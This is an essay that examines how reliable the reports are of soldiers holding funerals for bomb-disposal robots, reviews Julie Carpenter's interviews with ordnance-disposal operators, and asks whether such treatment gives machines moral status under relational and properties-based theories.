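# Soldiers' funerals for bomb-disposal robots as evidence about the moral status of machines

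## The reported funerals and where the stories come from

American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan used thousands of small robots to inspect and destroy roadside bombs, and many reports describe soldiers who named these machines, decorated them and mourned their loss. The best-known report is about a robot called Boomer. As writers usually tell it, Boomer searched for bombs ahead of a unit at Camp Taji, a base north of Baghdad, until an explosion destroyed it. The soldiers then gave it a military funeral with a 21-gun salute and awarded it a Purple Heart, the medal for American service members wounded or killed by an enemy, and a Bronze Star, which honours heroism or distinguished service in a combat zone.

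The story often comes up in discussions of whether a machine could have moral status. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others owe it something. Someone who smashes a neighbour's car wrongs only the neighbour, but someone who beats the neighbour's dog also wrongs the dog. A funeral with medals looks as if the soldiers thought they owed something to the robot too. *Why do we get sad when robots die?*, a 2019 essay in The Outline by a doctoral student in philosophy, goes from Boomer's funeral to the question of what makes humans valuable for their own sake. Such arguments depend on the funeral having happened, and the evidence that it did is poor.

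Boomer was supposedly a MARCbot, short for Multi-function Agile Remote-Controlled Robot. A MARCbot weighs about 32 pounds and looks like a toy truck with a camera on a tall mast. A soldier decides where it goes, driving it from as far as 300 metres away. The American firm Exponent built more than a thousand of them for the Army at about $19,000 each, which is cheap for a military robot.

The Army wanted the MARCbot for ordinary patrols. Before then, a patrol that found a suspicious object had to walk up and look or wait for a team from explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), the military specialty of finding and disarming bombs. EOD teams had their own robots, mostly the PackBot and the TALON, which cost more and had an arm for handling the bomb. Like the MARCbot, these robots were teleoperated, meaning a person drove them from a distance.

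### The Reddit thread

The story of the Taji funeral comes from a Reddit comment. On 18 September 2013, PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) reported the findings of Julie Carpenter, a University of Washington researcher who had interviewed 23 EOD personnel about their robots. Veterans discussed the report on Reddit and told stories of their own. One of them, with the username mastersterling, wrote that some of the "grunts I worked with" had lost a MARCbot, awarded it a Purple Heart and a Bronze Star, and buried it at Taji with "a full burial detail" and a 21-gun salute. The user added that the ceremony upset some people, but that the robots can develop a personality and save many lives. Schroeder quoted the comment the next day in *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots*, written for the online news site the Daily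 Dot.

No earlier account of a funeral at Taji seems to exist. The comment is second-hand, since mastersterling describes what other soldiers did and does not claim to have attended. It includes no date, unit or name for the robot. "Grunts" is slang for infantry, so the mourners were probably infantrymen rather than bomb-disposal specialists, which is consistent with the type of robot.

The comment still has some value as evidence. In the same discussion, mastersterling described taking part in an operation in which a PackBot nicknamed Danny DeVito tore a bomb apart on a bridge where a TALON had got into trouble. The team ended up calling the TALON Owen Wilson, after the actor, who was in the news at the time. That news broke in August 2007, so mastersterling apparently worked with such robots around then and was well placed to hear about a funeral, or perhaps to see one.

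Boomer and the robot reportedly buried at Taji were two different machines, described by different people in the same exchange. Slate's *Are Soldiers Too Emotionally Attached to Military Robots?* quoted the exchange on 20 September 2013. A veteran mourned Boomer, a robot lost to the Mahdi Army, a Shia militia that fought American forces mainly between 2004 and 2008. Another user replied "I am sorry for your loss" and described the burial of a different robot. University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says* prints that reply under mastersterling's name, with the condolence and the Taji funeral together. The quoted posts don't mention a funeral for Boomer or name the robot that reportedly had one.

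### Later tellings

Mistakes appeared almost at once. Slate wrote of the second user's "own fallen comrade", although the robot had belonged to other soldiers. University of Washington Magazine placed Taji in Tajikistan. The Christian Science Monitor, in *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute*, published on 23 September, reported several salutes instead of one and wrote that military robots in general had received Purple Hearts.

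By February 2014, Kyle Chayka had written in Newsweek of "elaborate funerals for robots", with salutes, valor medals and memorial markers. The Afflictor blog post *Soldiers Are Developing Some Unorthodox Relationships With Their Machines* reproduces the passage. The sentence about funerals appears among quotations from operators Carpenter interviewed, and Chayka then credits "the anecdotes above" to those interviews, so a reader would naturally conclude that the operators had told Carpenter about the salutes and medals. But when Sambhi (2014) repeated the sentence in *ASPI suggests*, on an Australian policy blog, the words "elaborate funerals" linked to Megan Garber's article "Funerals for Fallen Robots", which The Atlantic had published on 20 September 2013.

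Garber's article may also be where the stories of the two robots were first combined. *The Afterlives of Memorial Materials* (Nansen, Hjorth and colleagues, 2019), a set of conference papers on death and digital media, cites only Garber's article for a 21-gun salute in honour of Boomer. The combined story was standard by then. Gorvett had told it in a 2018 BBC article, *How humans bond with robot colleagues*, which gives the robot as Boomer, the place as Taji and the year as 2013.

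The funeral cannot have taken place in 2013, because the last American combat units left Iraq in December 2011 and troops began to return only in 2014. The Reddit thread dates from 2013, and somebody evidently took the date of the report for the date of the event. Nansen and colleagues write that "in 2013" soldiers "were reported to have held" the funeral, and a hurried reader could take 2013 as the date of either the report or the funeral. The Outline states that the soldiers held it in 2013 and contrasts the ceremony with the lack of any American funeral for the thousands of Iraqi civilians who died that year. One could make that comparison for other years of the war, but the funeral did not take place in 2013.

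The anthropologist Roberto González gives the fullest version in *Requiem for a War Robot* (2022), an excerpt from a book on automated warfare. He describes soldiers and Marines around an open grave in 114-degree heat as a bugle sounds "Taps" and a soldier fires the salute. In his account, the mourners include members of an elite Army EOD unit, and Boomer has been with the team for years. Only the burial and the salute appear in the Reddit comment, and González names no witness for the other details. The EOD unit is a particularly odd addition, because mastersterling wrote of grunts and the Army bought MARCbots for patrols with no EOD team at hand.

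González, Gorvett and The Outline also leave out the people who objected to the funeral. González quotes mastersterling's remark that the robots "can develop a personality" but starts the quotation just after the words about people getting upset. This is a serious omission if the funeral is to count as evidence of how soldiers regarded their robots, because the only known source for it reports that soldiers, or at least some people who knew of the ceremony, disagreed about it.

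González did speak to veterans, and his essay includes original material. A Marine told him about a robot of the type nicknamed "Johnny 5" that had survived so many explosions that its team began tattooing it with marker pens. When a bomb finally destroyed it, each member reportedly took home a tattooed part, but the Marine introduced this ending with "story has it", which marks it as hearsay. Another Marine's complaint about a robot that its team disliked and destroyed matches, almost word for word, a Reddit post that Schroeder quoted in 2013, so González's interviews and the Reddit discussion are not fully independent.

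None of these writers cites a military record of the Taji funeral, and no photograph of it seems to have surfaced. The missing record proves little, because the armed forces do not award medals to equipment. Any Purple Heart for a robot was an unofficial gesture by the people who lost it, and such gestures leave no paperwork. A photograph would be more reasonable to expect, given how many soldiers carried cameras. The only evidence for the funeral of an unnamed MARCbot at Taji is one second-hand, anonymous comment, but the funeral may well have happened, probably years before 2013. The report of Boomer's funeral appears to be a mistake, and the details of the grave, the bugle and the heat cannot be traced to a source.

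### Scooby-Doo, the colonel and the mock medals

Gorvett suggests that Boomer's funeral may have been the first for a robot, but earlier reports mention others. In Live Science's *Real Soldiers Love Their Robot Brethren*, from May 2009, the defence analyst P. W. Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, said teams had given their robots promotions, Purple Hearts "and even a military funeral". Gizmodo's *The Sad Story of a Real Life R2-D2*, online by January 2012, also mentions EOD units that held funerals. Neither account gives a unit, place or witness, so neither can be traced. Singer may have heard about the ceremony at Taji, if it took place around 2007.

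A better-documented story comes from Joel Garreau, who wrote about soldiers and their robots for The Washington Post in May 2007. Hills quotes the main passage in *Robots Are a Soldier's Best Friend*. Ted Bogosh, a Marine master sergeant, ran the robot repair shop at Camp Victory, near Baghdad. A bomb-disposal technician came in carrying a small box with what was left of a robot he had named Scooby-Doo. The largest piece was the head, a three-by-three-by-four-inch block that held the camera, and somebody had painted the robot's mission record on the side. The technician was visibly upset and told Bogosh that he wanted Scooby-Doo back, not a new robot.

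This story comes first-hand from a named witness, Bogosh, who told a reporter about his own conversation with the technician. Bogosh could vouch for what the technician said and how he looked, but not for what the technician believed about the machine. The story has also changed less in the retelling than the Taji story. In Singer's version the technician has tears in his eyes, which is slightly stronger than "visibly upset". Gizmodo adds the tally on the robot's head: 17 roadside bombs, one car bomb and one unexploded bomb, or 19 missions in all.

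Gizmodo got its details with help from iRobot, the company that made Scooby-Doo, and thanks four iRobot employees by name. The article is part of a series about the company's military machines. Scooby-Doo's remains went to iRobot's own small museum in Massachusetts, which displays them with a plaque. A manufacturer has an interest in a story about a soldier who loved its product too much to accept another, so the more sentimental details deserve less weight. The core of the story does not depend on the company, because Bogosh had told it years earlier from the Marines' side.

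Other anecdotes also come through manufacturers, and these are much weaker. González mentions EOD team members who wrote to robot makers to praise their machines' bravery, but doesn't say who wrote or to which firm. Gorvett describes a box of robot parts that reached a manufacturer with a note that read "can you fix it?" This may be another version of the Scooby-Doo story, since that robot also arrived in a box and ended up with its maker. Singer's account of an EOD soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a disabled robot apparently did not come through a company, but it is second-hand and doesn't name the soldier.

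Garreau's article is also the source of the story of the colonel, which Hoijtink and Tröstl retell in *The Intimacies of Soldier-Robot Relations and the Making of Remote Warfare*. At an Army test site in the southern Arizona desert, soldiers watched a trial of a robot about five feet long, modelled on a stick insect, that cleared mines by setting them off. Each explosion blew off a leg, and the robot got up and continued on the rest, until it was dragging itself along on the last one. Its designer, a physicist, was pleased because it was working as he had programmed it to. The colonel in command ordered a halt. When the physicist asked what was wrong, the colonel said the test was "inhumane".

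The colonel is unnamed and the trial undated in this account. It is second-hand at best, and it gives the designer's side of the exchange, including his satisfaction and puzzlement, but not the colonel's. It is still more interesting than the other stories for the question of moral status. The technician at Camp Victory grieved for a machine that had protected him, and he could have grieved that way while thinking of it as a treasured possession. The colonel had no history with the stick-insect robot that anyone mentions. If he meant the word seriously, he objected to what the test was doing to the robot itself. He may equally have meant that the sight was hard on the people watching, or have been half joking.

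*Robots on the battlefield* (2007), a short item in the November issue of Armed Forces Journal, is the usual early reference for the medals and promotions. It reports that soldiers gave their scout robots names, honorary "promotions" and "Purple Hearts", with both honours in quotation marks in the original. The item names no unit or soldier, and it turns immediately to the views of iRobot's president on how much robots contribute to the war. Garreau had described medals and "battlefield promotions" six months earlier, so the journal may have been following him. Gizmodo later added a rank, staff sergeant, but again no name. The individual stories can't be traced, but there are enough of them from 2007 onwards that some teams probably did hand out mock honours. The quotation marks suggest that contemporaries understood the honours as a kind of joke, though that doesn't necessarily mean the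 soldiers felt nothing.

Carpenter gave the closest thing to first-hand testimony about a robot's funeral in a remark to PBS NewsHour before the Reddit thread began. She said operators would tell her they were angry at losing an important tool, and might then call the robot a "poor little guy" or mention having held a funeral for it.

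## What bomb-disposal operators told Julie Carpenter

Carpenter's remark about funerals came out of her doctoral research in education at the University of Washington. Her dissertation, *The Quiet Professional* (2013), examined how EOD personnel got on with the robots they used every day and whether their feelings about the machines affected their work. She interviewed people who had driven the robots themselves, so the dissertation is much better evidence than the stories about Boomer or Scooby-Doo.

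### The interviews

Carpenter recruited participants between March and August 2011 through Facebook and LinkedIn groups, emails to ordnance companies, and fliers in veterans' hospitals and near military bases. Her notices invited anyone who had trained and worked with robots in the American military, without mentioning explosive ordnance disposal (EOD). But her first contacts came from the local EOD community and led her to others in it, so all 23 participants belonged to that specialty. They were 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49, with an average of 13 years' service. Fifteen had served in the Army, five in the Air Force, two in the Navy and one in the Marines. Each received $35.

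Carpenter interviewed nine of the operators in coffee shops and 14 over Skype. Each session took about an hour. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their background and then talked for roughly 40 minutes. The interviews were semi-structured, so Carpenter had 12 questions but could follow up on anything interesting. For instance, she asked for a story about working with robots in the field, and asked how participants felt about the robot they had worked with longest. Her notices described a study of human-robot teamwork and didn't mention attachment. But at least one participant seems to have known what interested her, since he brought up "the whole thing about emotional relations with robots" himself.

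Carpenter and a doctoral colleague then read all the transcripts separately and labelled passages with short codes. They started with 38 codes, compared their readings, revised the codes and grouped them into broader themes. Two serving EOD members checked the findings. One, whom she calls Jeremy, had said that "you always have problems with" robots, and asked her to change "always" to "can".

This method is a good way to learn what kinds of things operators say, but a poor way to count how many say them. Carpenter doesn't say how many participants named a robot or felt its loss. Her findings chapter quotes 12 of the 23 about robots, and five of those 12 describe naming them. She also never watched the teams at work. She acknowledges that the sample was too small to compare the branches of the military, and writes that her findings indicate "relationships, not empirical certainties". She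 cites a larger study, Kolb's 2012 web survey of 746 soldiers, which did not establish that soldiers became emotionally attached to robots, although Kolb thought combat stress might help a bond form.

### A tool with a name

Carpenter asked every participant twice what a robot is, once in the questionnaire and once at the end of the interview. She reports that they all defined it as a tool, a mechanical system or a machine. Connor, a 22-year-old Army sergeant, wrote "remote platform", and nobody described a robot as anything like a living thing.

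Several participants dismissed the idea of attachment. Aaron, also from the Army, said that if operators felt anything towards a robot, it was "anger and frustration", because the machines lost radio contact and sometimes started spinning in circles for no reason he could find. Mino, from the Air Force, remembered one that swerved out of control and banged into walls. Rashad, an Army staff sergeant, said his team used robots "because they're expendable".

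Operators gave robots names, called them "he" or "she" and described feeling a loss when a bomb destroyed one. They didn't talk about their other everyday equipment this way. Jed, a Navy senior chief petty officer, expressed mixed feelings within a single answer. He said he was angry when a robot blew up, partly because he was now "one step closer" to having to get out of the truck himself. He felt a little melancholy about a robot that had "given its life to save you". But he also called it "just a machine, a tool" and said he was happy that the bomb had hit the robot and not the team, before adding, "Poor little fella."

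Carpenter calls this mixture the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. Operators know that the robot is a machine, depend on it and get annoyed by its faults. But it also moves around and does a job that a person would otherwise have to do, and they have no settled way of treating such a machine. "Dilemma" may be too strong a word, since most of the operators she quotes seem comfortable switching between two ways of talking.

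Operators talked about one another quite differently from how they talked about robots. Simon, a Marine with a long career in EOD, said that anyone wearing an EOD patch is family. Participants described a bond built on shared training, constant talk and arguments over the best plan, and Carpenter found that they rarely expected the same of robots. Brady, an Army sergeant who was fond of his robot, hedged when he called robots "kind of part of the family, almost". Ben, from the Air Force, said that losing a robot was nowhere near as bad as having a buddy wounded.

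The Defense Department classifies military dogs as equipment, just as it does robots, but Carpenter quotes a spokesman at Lackland Air Force Base who said no handler would ever speak of a dog that way. The bomb-disposal operators, by contrast, used the word "tool" for their robots without prompting.

### Extension, mascot and companion

Carpenter found that operators became attached to the robot as an extension of themselves, as a mascot or animal, or as a humanlike companion.

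David, an Army sergeant, called the robot "just an extension of my hands". Simon said that people could recognise the operator from the way a robot moved, though he added that they said so humorously. In both accounts, any personality in the robot belongs to its operator. Jed's ideal robot was a full human avatar that would let him work on a bomb without the limits of his own body. Omar didn't even want a robot to right itself after a fall unless he told it to. These operators wanted more control over the robot and didn't want it to act on its own.

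Wade, from the Army National Guard, thought of his robot as a dog and called it Fido. He kept it clean, charged its batteries and put it away safely when he wasn't using it. A colleague named Edison called his own robot Ed, so one team could have one robot that was a mascot and another that was an extension of its operator. The names of the operators and robots are all pseudonyms. Carpenter explained in an interview with Holland Michel, *The Professor of Robot Love*, that the bomb-disposal community is so small that a robot's real name might have identified its operator.

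Brady came closest to treating a robot as a person. His team had a TALON called Elly, and he coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while he used it to take explosives apart. Afterwards he washed the dirt off "her". But when Carpenter asked about losing a robot, he doubted he would really be sad, because the team had spares. Each robot had quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and if a bomb destroyed one he had driven for four months, he would "have to learn a whole new robot". The technician who wanted Scooby-Doo back and refused a replacement may have had a similar practical reason, as well as his grief.

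### Humour, loneliness and fear

Ben told Carpenter about a friend in Iraq whose robot was working on a bomb when it went off. The team brought what Ben called the "carcass" back to base, and the next day a sign appeared with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" Ben described a real sense of loss followed by "inevitable kidding". The sign is a joke at the operator's expense, and the joke only works if everyone can imagine the robot as a victim while knowing it isn't one.

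Carpenter found that operators always joked when they treated a robot as a teammate. She contrasts this with Nass and Moon's earlier finding that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, since the operators mostly knew what they were doing. But the jokes are weak evidence that they didn't care about the robots, because they also joked about things that might have killed them. Jed said his team went over each mission when they came back, and started laughing once they understood what had happened and knew everyone was safe.

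Loneliness seems to have mattered too. Towards the end of Connor's tour, his team slept in its truck five or six nights a week. They couldn't leave the TALON outside, so it lay in the centre aisle, and the junior member named it Danielle "so he'd have a woman to cuddle with at night". After an explosion destroyed Danielle, the team got a new robot and voted on a name. Connor said the names were meant to be funny and keep morale up. Carpenter thinks they also helped the team cope with loneliness. Jed recalled that married men's robots were male and single men's were female, but he had known only two single operators.

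Operators mostly named the robots they had spent a lot of time with. Jed also thought younger teams named them more often. He had worked with one young team that did and an older one that didn't.

Operators repeatedly expressed fear when they talked about caring for their robots. Wade looked after Fido because "if something happened to the robot, well then, it was your turn". An operator Carpenter calls Marshall said he loved the robot and called it "the greatest tool ever made for EOD operations". It gave him what he needed most, which was distance from the bomb. His affection was gratitude that he didn't have to put on the bomb suit.

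The Army had also encouraged people to talk about robots as teammates. In a 2010 recruitment video that Carpenter describes, a sergeant says his team has three men and points to a TALON as "our fourth member". She thinks such messages may influence how soldiers treat the machines. The comradeship in these stories may therefore have come from the Army's publicity as well as from work in the field.

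### Whether attachment changed decisions

Participants reported that danger to a robot did not affect their decisions. The dissertation includes only one exchange in which Carpenter asks about this directly, and Brady answered "yes and no". He would be reluctant to lose a robot he knew well, but if something might explode, he would send the robot rather than a person in a bomb suit. None of the operators Carpenter quotes describes protecting a robot at a person's expense.

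Their accounts of the job make this believable, since several said they had learned to put their emotions aside until the work was over. But an operator would be reluctant to admit having risked a teammate for a machine, and might not notice a moment's hesitation. Carpenter writes that she had less information on this point and recommends further research.

The university's press release, Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, was more alarming. It includes the operators' denials but ends with Carpenter's warning that emotional attachment "will affect your decision-making". The warning follows a passage about future robots that might look like people or animals. It is a prediction about machines the operators had never used, and it goes against what they said about the robots they worked with.

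Some journalists kept the distinction. Business Insider's *Some Soldiers Are So Attached To Their Battle Robots They Hold Funerals* mentions, in brackets, that the soldiers had denied any such bias. Slate asked whether soldiers were too invested in their "AI buddies", though a person was steering these machines. The press release also exaggerates. Armstrong writes that soldiers often named robots after a wife or girlfriend but "never an ex". The only similar passage in the dissertation is a joke by Jed, who guessed that the robots weren't named after ex-girlfriends because the men took good care of them.

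### The missing funeral

The remark that operators would "say they had a funeral for it" also comes from the press release, and PBS NewsHour repeated it. But Carpenter describes no funeral for a robot in her dissertation. The only burial in it is of Tubby, a military dog killed in the Second World War. A Marine wrote to the dog's owners that Tubby lay in the Marine cemetery under a cross with his name and rank, corporal. The closest thing to a robot's funeral is the sign about Ben's friend.

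This doesn't mean that Carpenter made the funerals up. She printed only excerpts from the interviews and removed details that could identify people, and a description of a funeral might well have identified someone. Operators may also have told her about one outside the recorded interviews. But in her remark she doesn't say how many people mentioned a funeral, what they did at it or whether they were serious. The remark supports little more than the claim that some operators spoke of holding funerals.

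Reporters soon claimed more. io9's *Soldiers are developing relationships with their battlefield robots* listed funerals among the things soldiers did because they were attached to their robots. By late October, Holland Michel, interviewing Carpenter, was crediting her study with finding that soldiers held funerals for destroyed robots and even fell in love with them. Her answers were much milder. She considered the operators' feelings normal for people who depended on a machine and looked after it, and treated the story of the soldier who slept beside Danielle as a joke.

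### The 2016 book and later remarks

Carpenter turned the research into a 188-page book, *Culture and Human-Robot Interaction in Militarized Spaces* (2016), with sections on narratives, metaphors and patterns. The publisher's description repeats the dissertation's two research questions, about what shapes operators' dealings with robots and how people shape the technology. It adds a third, about how using robots changes people and their culture, but mentions no new interviews.

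When the book came out, Carpenter put more weight on the robot as an extension of its operator. In *Relationships with Robots*, a Forbes interview (Lin, 2016), she said that operators sometimes blamed themselves when a robot failed, even if the fault was mechanical. She counted this extension of the self as a form of attachment and asked whether it might make someone hesitate for a split second. An operator could hesitate for this reason without believing that the robot had feelings or deserved protection. She left open whether losing a robot was more like denting a cherished car or losing a pet.

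Carpenter has said little about whether robots have moral status. In the interview with Lin, she said that people are "still trying to figure out how to treat these 'others'" and that she expected cultures to develop norms for it. She also called relationships with robots "not reciprocal". The harms she discussed there were to people, such as loneliness or relying too heavily on a machine for company. She did suggest that people will never completely understand what it is like to be a truly intelligent robot, but she was talking about a distant future, not the robots that EOD teams drove in Iraq.

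## The argument that social relations give robots moral status

Carpenter studied how operators felt about their robots and left open whether they owed the robots anything. The soldiers' behaviour would matter most under a theory defended by two philosophers of technology, Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna and David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University. Their relational approach holds that an entity's moral status arises from its relations with others and how they treat it. If they are right, a robot's funeral might be part of what gives the robot moral status.

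### Doubts about properties

Most philosophers who write about moral status begin with what an entity is like in itself. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, call this the properties approach and reduce it to three steps:

1. Having property P is enough for moral status S.
2. Entity E has property P.
3. So entity E has moral status S.

Peter Singer argues in *Animal Liberation* that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity to suffer or feel pleasure. On his view, people owe a dog something because it is sentient. Other philosophers base moral status on consciousness, rationality or autonomy.

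Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, doubts both premises. We can never be certain that another being has the property, because nobody can observe another's consciousness directly. We also can't be certain which property counts, because there is no "Book of Values" in which to look it up. Even philosophers who choose the same property may define it differently. Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, a critique of Gunkel's theory, gives autonomy as an example. One definition requires only that an agent can change its state without responding directly to an interaction, while another also requires it to perceive its surroundings and learn from experience.

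Coeckelbergh's second complaint is about the gap between what people believe and what they do. Owners of robot pets know that they own a machine, but they stroke it, talk to it and take care not to drop it. A defender of the properties approach has to call this a mistake, which Coeckelbergh thinks makes the behaviour look childish without explaining it. Jed, the Navy operator, showed the same gap in his mixed feelings about his lost robot.

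Gunkel and Coeckelbergh therefore argue that the decision about moral status comes first. People meet a person, an animal or a machine in some relationship, and in responding to it they decide whether it matters. They "find" the property that seems to justify the decision afterwards. Much of this account's appeal comes from history. Powerful people have often justified mistreating others by claiming that they lacked rationality or consciousness, and they chose tests that they themselves were sure to pass.

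In *Re-evaluating the form and communication of social robots*, Sandry retells a soldiers' story from Garreau's 2007 reporting that fits this account well. A robot called Sgt. Talon was known for being reliable and had kept working after explosions right in front of it. The one time it broke down, the robot sent in its place was destroyed. A member of the bomb-disposal team suggested that Sgt. Talon had shut down "because he knew something bad would happen". The team already respected the robot, and one of them then credited it with foresight. The robot had no foresight, and Sandry attributes such quirks to faulty software or hardware, harsh conditions and poor radio contact. People may well attribute properties to something after they have decided how to treat it, but they can be wrong about those properties.

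### Boomer under each approach

The evidence for Boomer's funeral is poor, but the story as usually told is a good test of the two theories.

If sentience is the property that counts, the first step is that anything sentient has moral status. The second step, that Boomer was sentient, fails because a MARCbot was a remote-controlled vehicle and nobody in the stories claims that it could feel anything. This doesn't show that Boomer had no moral status, since a property other than sentience might also be sufficient. Barrow describes a stronger version, in which an entity must have the relevant property to have moral status, and that version does rule Boomer out.

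Doubts about other minds do little to support Boomer's moral status. They are serious for a fish or an insect, where the evidence is hard to interpret, but there is no comparable evidence that a MARCbot had a mind. Coeckelbergh also weakens his own sceptical argument later in the same paper by asking why anyone should want absolute certainty about other beings. If people can know things about others without absolute certainty, they can know that a MARCbot didn't suffer.

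The relational argument would go like this:

1. The soldiers work with Boomer for a long time, and it faces explosions that might have killed them.
2. They come to treat it as a comrade and, when a bomb destroys it, they bury it with medals.
3. They describe it in words that suit a comrade, such as "brave".
4. So Boomer had the standing of a comrade, at least for them.

Carpenter's interviews make the early steps believable, but the fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. It also needs the premise that anything people treat as a comrade has some claim on them. Without this premise, the funeral is evidence of the soldiers' feelings and customs, but not of what they owed the robot.

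Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would probably object that this isn't an additional premise. They think others call on us to respond before we know what those others are, so the soldiers' behaviour was already a response to a moral demand. They describe this as deriving what something is from what we ought to do, instead of the other way round.

However, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's own example of farm animals is a problem for this reply. They criticise industrial farming for defining animals as raw materials. If treatment alone settled moral status, animals that everyone treated as raw materials would have none, and industrial farming would do them no wrong. So Gunkel and Coeckelbergh need some way to tell good responses from bad ones. Coeckelbergh accepts that some ways of seeing an entity are better than others, but says people have to judge this case by case, not by a general rule. In that case,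 the funeral at most raises the question of whether the soldiers responded well, without answering it.

### What the argument could establish

The premise has more or less work to do depending on how much one wants to conclude about Boomer.

If Boomer had full moral status, everyone had some reason not to harm it, including people who had never heard of it. Inferring this from the funeral requires believing that a few soldiers' treatment of a machine can create duties for everyone.

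A more modest conclusion is that Boomer had quasi-moral status, meaning that it deserved some consideration because of its place in the soldiers' lives, whether or not it had a mind. The argument's premise is much more plausible in this version. Most people would think it wrong for a soldier to kick the remains of a robot that his friends were burying. But his duty not to do so may be only indirect, meaning that it concerns the robot but is owed to his friends.

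One could also use the funeral only to describe how people come to give a machine moral status. That description doesn't need the premise, and it doesn't imply that anyone owed Boomer anything.

Coeckelbergh's 2013 paper is mostly descriptive. He writes that he makes no claims there about the moral status of intelligent robots, and he doubts that relations with robots can ever have the moral depth of an encounter with a true "other". Gunkel and Coeckelbergh go further in their 2025 chapter, where they present Gunkel's view that the roles robots and AI systems play in society "can and should" determine their moral and legal standing.

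The chapter also calls for more research into how people decide who or what has moral status. One of the early successes it cites is a study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, which used AI-generated art to investigate the moral standing of AI. The study appears in *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2022), a collection on the moral and legal status of social robots. Such research can test whether the relational account describes how people assign moral status, but it can't supply the missing premise, because finding that people grant a machine moral standing wouldn't show that they are right to do so.

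### Who cites the soldiers and for what

Gunkel used the soldiers as an example in a 2018 interview about his book *Robot Rights* with NIU Newsroom, his university's news service. He said that soldiers name their bomb-disposal robots, give them medals and promotions, and "even risk their own lives to protect the robot from harm". He wanted to show that such robots are not persons but are also not things that people feel free to abuse. He didn't conclude that the robots had rights. He said the book is "not a manifesto", and he offered the relational approach as a counterweight to the usual way of thinking, not as a complete moral theory.

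The remark about soldiers risking their lives goes well beyond the evidence. Singer's second-hand story about a soldier under machine-gun fire supports it, but Carpenter's interviews don't. The 2025 chapter doesn't mention the funerals, so Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's main argument doesn't depend on them.

Barrow discusses Boomer by name, citing Garber's Atlantic article, and uses the story both for and against the relational approach. To support it, Barrow uses Boomer to illustrate Gunkel's reply to the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that people should build robots as tools and treat them as such. Gunkel thinks this is unrealistic because people who work with robots form relationships with them. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, who oppose robot rights, answer that someone can love a car or an espresso machine even though it has no rights. They think people who treat such objects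 well are respecting the human work that went into them.

Barrow, defending the relational view, replies that Boomer's makers weren't the reason the soldiers honoured it. Other robots of the same model had the same makers and got no funeral. This is a good answer to the suggestion about human work, but it doesn't address the point about the espresso machine, that loving something doesn't show that it has rights.

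Sandry, a communication scholar, gives the military robots the most attention. She treats them as nonhuman "others" that people can work with and respect, an idea she adapts from Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who thought that ethics begins when we face another person. Sandry expressly sets the ethical question aside because she is interested in communication, so she is not claiming that the robots have moral status. She argues that soldiers work better with a robot if they see it as a little like a person or an animal while remembering that it is a machine. She calls this "tempered" anthropomorphism, and notes that the soldiers could still send the robot into danger.

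In *Social Robots and Society* (2023), the philosopher Sven Nyholm and several co-authors describe funerals held in Japan for AIBO, Sony's robot dog, after the company stopped supporting older models. They use the funerals to show how deeply people can become attached to robots, but don't infer that AIBO had moral status.

The philosopher John Danaher would also include some robots in the moral community. He thinks that if a robot consistently behaves like a being with moral status, we should treat it as one, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. Boomer wouldn't qualify, because its driver controlled most of what it did. The soldiers' mourning wouldn't change this, since Danaher's test concerns only the robot's behaviour.

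Gunkel comes closest to using the soldiers in an argument about moral status, while Sandry uses them to illustrate attachment and teamwork. None of these writers argues directly from a soldier's funeral for a robot to the robot's full moral status. Barrow spells out what the relational approach would imply about Boomer in order to criticise that approach.

### Relativism

Vincent Müller and Kęstutis Mosakas object that the relational approach leads to relativism. If moral status depends on relationships and people have different relationships with the same thing, there seems to be no fact about its status and, Müller complains, "anything goes". According to Nyholm et al., Müller thinks that damaging a robot may wrong an owner who is attached to it but can't wrong the robot, any more than one can wrong a pencil or a toaster. Barrow applies the relativism objection to Boomer. Someone who had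 never worked with the robot might say it was one of many just like it, and the relational approach offers no way to decide between this person and the mourners.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that relativism can still include standards. They quote Robert Scott, a scholar of rhetoric, who thought people have to establish standards together and keep renewing them. They also appeal to ethical pluralism, the view that cultures can share norms but interpret them differently. Barrow isn't persuaded, because pluralists usually accept several basic moral values, while Gunkel rejects any criteria that come before the relationship. Without some shared values, it is hard to see what the different cultures would be interpreting.

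Coeckelbergh has a better reply. He argues that once a community's language and practices establish something's moral status, that status becomes a social fact that individuals can't change just by thinking differently. Money and marriage work this way, so moral status might too.

But Boomer belonged to several communities at once. The mourners reportedly treated the robot as a comrade, other people were upset by the ceremony, and the Defense Department classified robots as equipment. If the largest community decides, Boomer was equipment, but if the unit decides, any small group can give moral status to whatever it likes, which is close to Müller's worry. Coeckelbergh wrote in 2013 that moral standing can't be declared and has to grow, although in his more recent work he gives declarations a part in creating it. On either view, a single disputed ceremony that may have been partly a joke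 would do little to give a robot moral standing.

### Hidden properties

Henrik Skaug Sætra, whose objection Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, argues that the relational approach is really a form of the properties approach, because how we relate to something depends on what it is like. Nyholm agrees with Gunkel that people don't usually decide how to treat a being by first listing its properties, but he thinks that properties, especially mental ones, still help determine how it should be treated.

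Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never wanted to get rid of properties. In their view, properties matter as they appear to us within a relationship, and we have no access to what a thing is like apart from how it appears. They also reverse Sætra's charge, calling the properties approach a disguised form of relationalism because people choose the properties to justify relationships they already have.

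This is a reasonable answer to Sætra. Bomb-disposal operators talked fondly about robots but not about their other everyday equipment, so the robots' properties evidently mattered. But soldiers also treated robots of the same model very differently, so those properties alone didn't determine the relationship.

It is a much weaker answer to Nyholm. The colonel in Garreau's story stopped a mine-clearing test, calling it "inhumane", as a robot dragged itself along on its last leg. If two such robots looked and moved exactly alike but only one felt pain, the colonel would have a far stronger reason to stop the test for that one, even if he couldn't tell which it was. The robots' appearance can't explain the difference, because they appear the same to him.

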